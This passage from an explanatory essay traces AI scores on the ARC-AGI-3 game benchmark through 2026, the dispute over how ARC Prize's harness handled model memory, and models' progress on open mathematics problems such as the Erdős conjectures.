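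These rules push weak scores toward zero. A model that finished only the first level of every game, at the slowest permitted pace, would score about 0.3%. If it played those levels as efficiently as the baseline, it would score only 6.7%.

ARC Prize's listed human score of 100% again overstates what one person can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The estimate is plausible because many testers didn't finish every level, and half of those who finished a level used at least as many actions as the baseline. The average was probably lower on the harder hidden games.

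### From under 1% to 81%

Sources differ on the best score at launch. ARC Prize (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26% in its launch post. The website Noqta lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%, while the paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. All three scores are far below the 69.2% that Opus 4.6 had scored on ARC-AGI-2 the month before. People who thought the gains were narrow would have predicted this drop.

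Scores stayed near zero for a few months and then rose quickly. These are results on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface:

| Reported | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best launch model | 0.26% to 0.50% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
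| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on games that people can play, a result The Algorithmic Bridge called "scandalously bad and scandalously good." The score was poor for a model that had just scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but it was also about five times the previous record.

The record on ARC-AGI-2 took ten months to climb from 3.0% to 69.2%. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. By then, a model using the standard harness was probably doing better than the average person, if OpenAI's estimate for the public games is roughly right.

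A fast recovery is consistent with general gains, but it could also be explained by companies training their models on many similar games. ARC Prize tries to limit its official results to systems without special preparation, and practicing on the public games should help less because the hidden ones have different rules. Neither safeguard rules out training on a wide range of invented games.

Results on other tasks are mixed. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends, but the model could have known the first game in the series. GPT-6 Astra's eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 didn't carry over to every task. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, the same as its predecessor. It had improved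 at long knowledge-work projects and at avoiding false answers, but had become worse at some scientific programming and at reasoning over long texts.

### What went wrong in the early games

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find out why they failed. AI coding tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three patterns.

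Most often, a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. The game required turning the container and then dipping it to copy a target picture, but the model never combined the two actions.

The models also mistook the games for others from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and a wall of bricks.

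A model could also win a level without working out its rules. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never got past it.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. (The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker, because it didn't return its reasoning in the standard test. ARC Prize relied on separate runs designed to make it describe its thinking.)

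Much of this resembles Marcus's complaint that models fall back on familiar patterns when a problem is new, but OpenAI soon found another explanation for part of it.

### The dispute over the harness

After reading ARC Prize's analysis, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found two problems in how the harness handled the model's memory. After every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning that had led to it. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 full grids at one character per cell.

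OpenAI then ran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison favors OpenAI because its figure comes from the public games, which are easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the standard harness and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

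ARC Prize had good reason to keep its harness simple, because a person who has studied the games can build a lot of help into the software around a model, and the score then partly measures that person's intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness that the foundation itself filled with human knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 using three public games, and that ARC Prize then tried it on others. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game and stayed at 0% in another.

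Other teams soon reported near-perfect scores with elaborate harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. If a game scored below 80, their system reran it with a second model and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. These results show that models could do far more with help than on their own, but not how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the people who designed the system.

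ARC Prize also took the Duke result as proof that models could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning for ARC-AGI-3 scores. Models receive each grid as text, as they did on the older puzzles. The Duke result doesn't show which view is right, because the harness let the model run Python code on its record of the game, and the code may have helped it read the grids.

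OpenAI's two settings were a different case from these harnesses, since OpenAI hadn't developed them for the games. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted general settings that are available to every customer, as long as ARC Prize reports them along with the cost. Chollet still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it under its standard harness and again with OpenAI's memory features, and it now publishes both kinds of score. Faisal gives the corresponding December figures for two newer models:

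| Model | Standard harness | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning off | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra did better with its memory features on and reasoning switched off than at maximum reasoning under the standard harness. This suggests that a usable record of the game mattered at least as much as keeping the hidden reasoning. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

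The standard harness measures how well a model performs when it must decide what to write down for later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and the shared interface makes it easier to compare different companies' models. The second setup is closer to how customers use the model. It also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

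Some reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. The Next Web did this in its launch coverage and later gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison. That is still a very large gain for one generation of models.

This memory problem can't explain the low launch scores on ARC-AGI-2 or Humanity's Last Exam, because a model answers each of those questions in one reply and has no earlier turns to lose. It could affect FrontierMath more, since models can run code over several steps before they answer, but even tripling the first FrontierMath scores would have left all six models at 6% or less. The dispute matters most for interactive tests, where a low score may reflect the harness's memory as much as the model's reasoning. Tripling GPT-5.5's 0.43% would give about 1.3%, so the same correction would probably not have removed the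 collapse in spring 2026, though this estimate is unreliable because the score is so close to zero.

### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics avoids several weaknesses of the earlier tests. Nobody can leak the solution to an open problem, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. A model that has to supply a complete proof also can't get by with careful calculation and a lucky guess, as critics had suspected on FrontierMath.

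Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. For a conjecture to be included, a human solution to it had to merit a paper in a leading journal. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model can't use the internet, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

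By October 29, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, or a quarter. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August.

Epoch AI counts solutions by anyone, whether or not they used AI, and includes its own less formal attempts with larger budgets, so the 17 are not any one model's score. The starting score was also guaranteed to be zero, as in adversarial filtering, because Bloom included only unsolved problems. But filtering matters less here because a proof of an open conjecture is research in its own right, whatever share of the list it represents.

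FrontierMath scores had already risen steeply by June 2026, before models began to solve well-known open problems that summer and fall. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving one of these, the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if no single broken link would split a network, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice.

Rising FrontierMath scores were therefore a useful sign that research results were coming, at least for the field as a whole. The Erdős count pools everyone's work, so it can't show whether the models with the highest FrontierMath scores also solved the most open problems. Nor did the scores indicate when a particular famous problem would be solved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of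 prime numbers, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A computer has checked the proof.

ARC-AGI-3 was a much worse guide to research ability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a long-standing conjecture but scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games under the standard harness. A skeptic could take this as proof that the model's abilities were uneven. It also means that a model can score low on a test people find easy and still do work that almost no person could do.

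There is less evidence from fields where answers are harder to check than in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Anthropic chose these examples of its own models' work, so they show what the models can do at their best but not how often they succeed.

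### What skeptics can still point to

The harness explains only part of the collapse in March 2026. Models that had become good at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles could barely play ARC-AGI-3's games, while some people finished each game on their first try. The recovery came mostly from new models, which took months of further training and engineering, whereas a person learns an unfamiliar game within minutes. The high scores in December therefore don't show that models learn as efficiently as people.

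They also cost more than human players. Astra's 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 per game across the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

The contest's $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 also remains unclaimed. It requires a score of 100%, and according to Faisal the 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%. The unclaimed prize is weak evidence about frontier models, though, because contest entries run offline with limited computing and winners must publish their solutions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% couldn't have won under those rules.

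ARC Prize shares some of the skeptics' caution. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and after Astra's result it repeated that it was not claiming the model was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test is meant to require inventing new ideas rather than using known ones.

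People who think the gains were general can answer much of this with ARC Prize's own results. Before the launch, the foundation expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even on games they could solve. With its memory features on, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Models had lacked this skill in March but showed it by September, in games whose rules the companies hadn't seen.

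A low first score on ARC-AGI-4 may also be harder to interpret than the low scores on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles ordinary people could solve. Many people would struggle to invent a new idea on demand, so the test will need a human baseline.

The proofs of open problems are already relevant to whether models can invent. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, as signs that AI can exhaustively work through problems once someone has stated them formally. ARC Prize also says that such work draws on the same abilities as the games, including planning, memory and exploration. A skeptic could still argue that choosing a problem, or inventing the concepts needed to state it, is harder than solving it. The proofs can't settle that question, because Erdős and Riemann had already supplied the problems.
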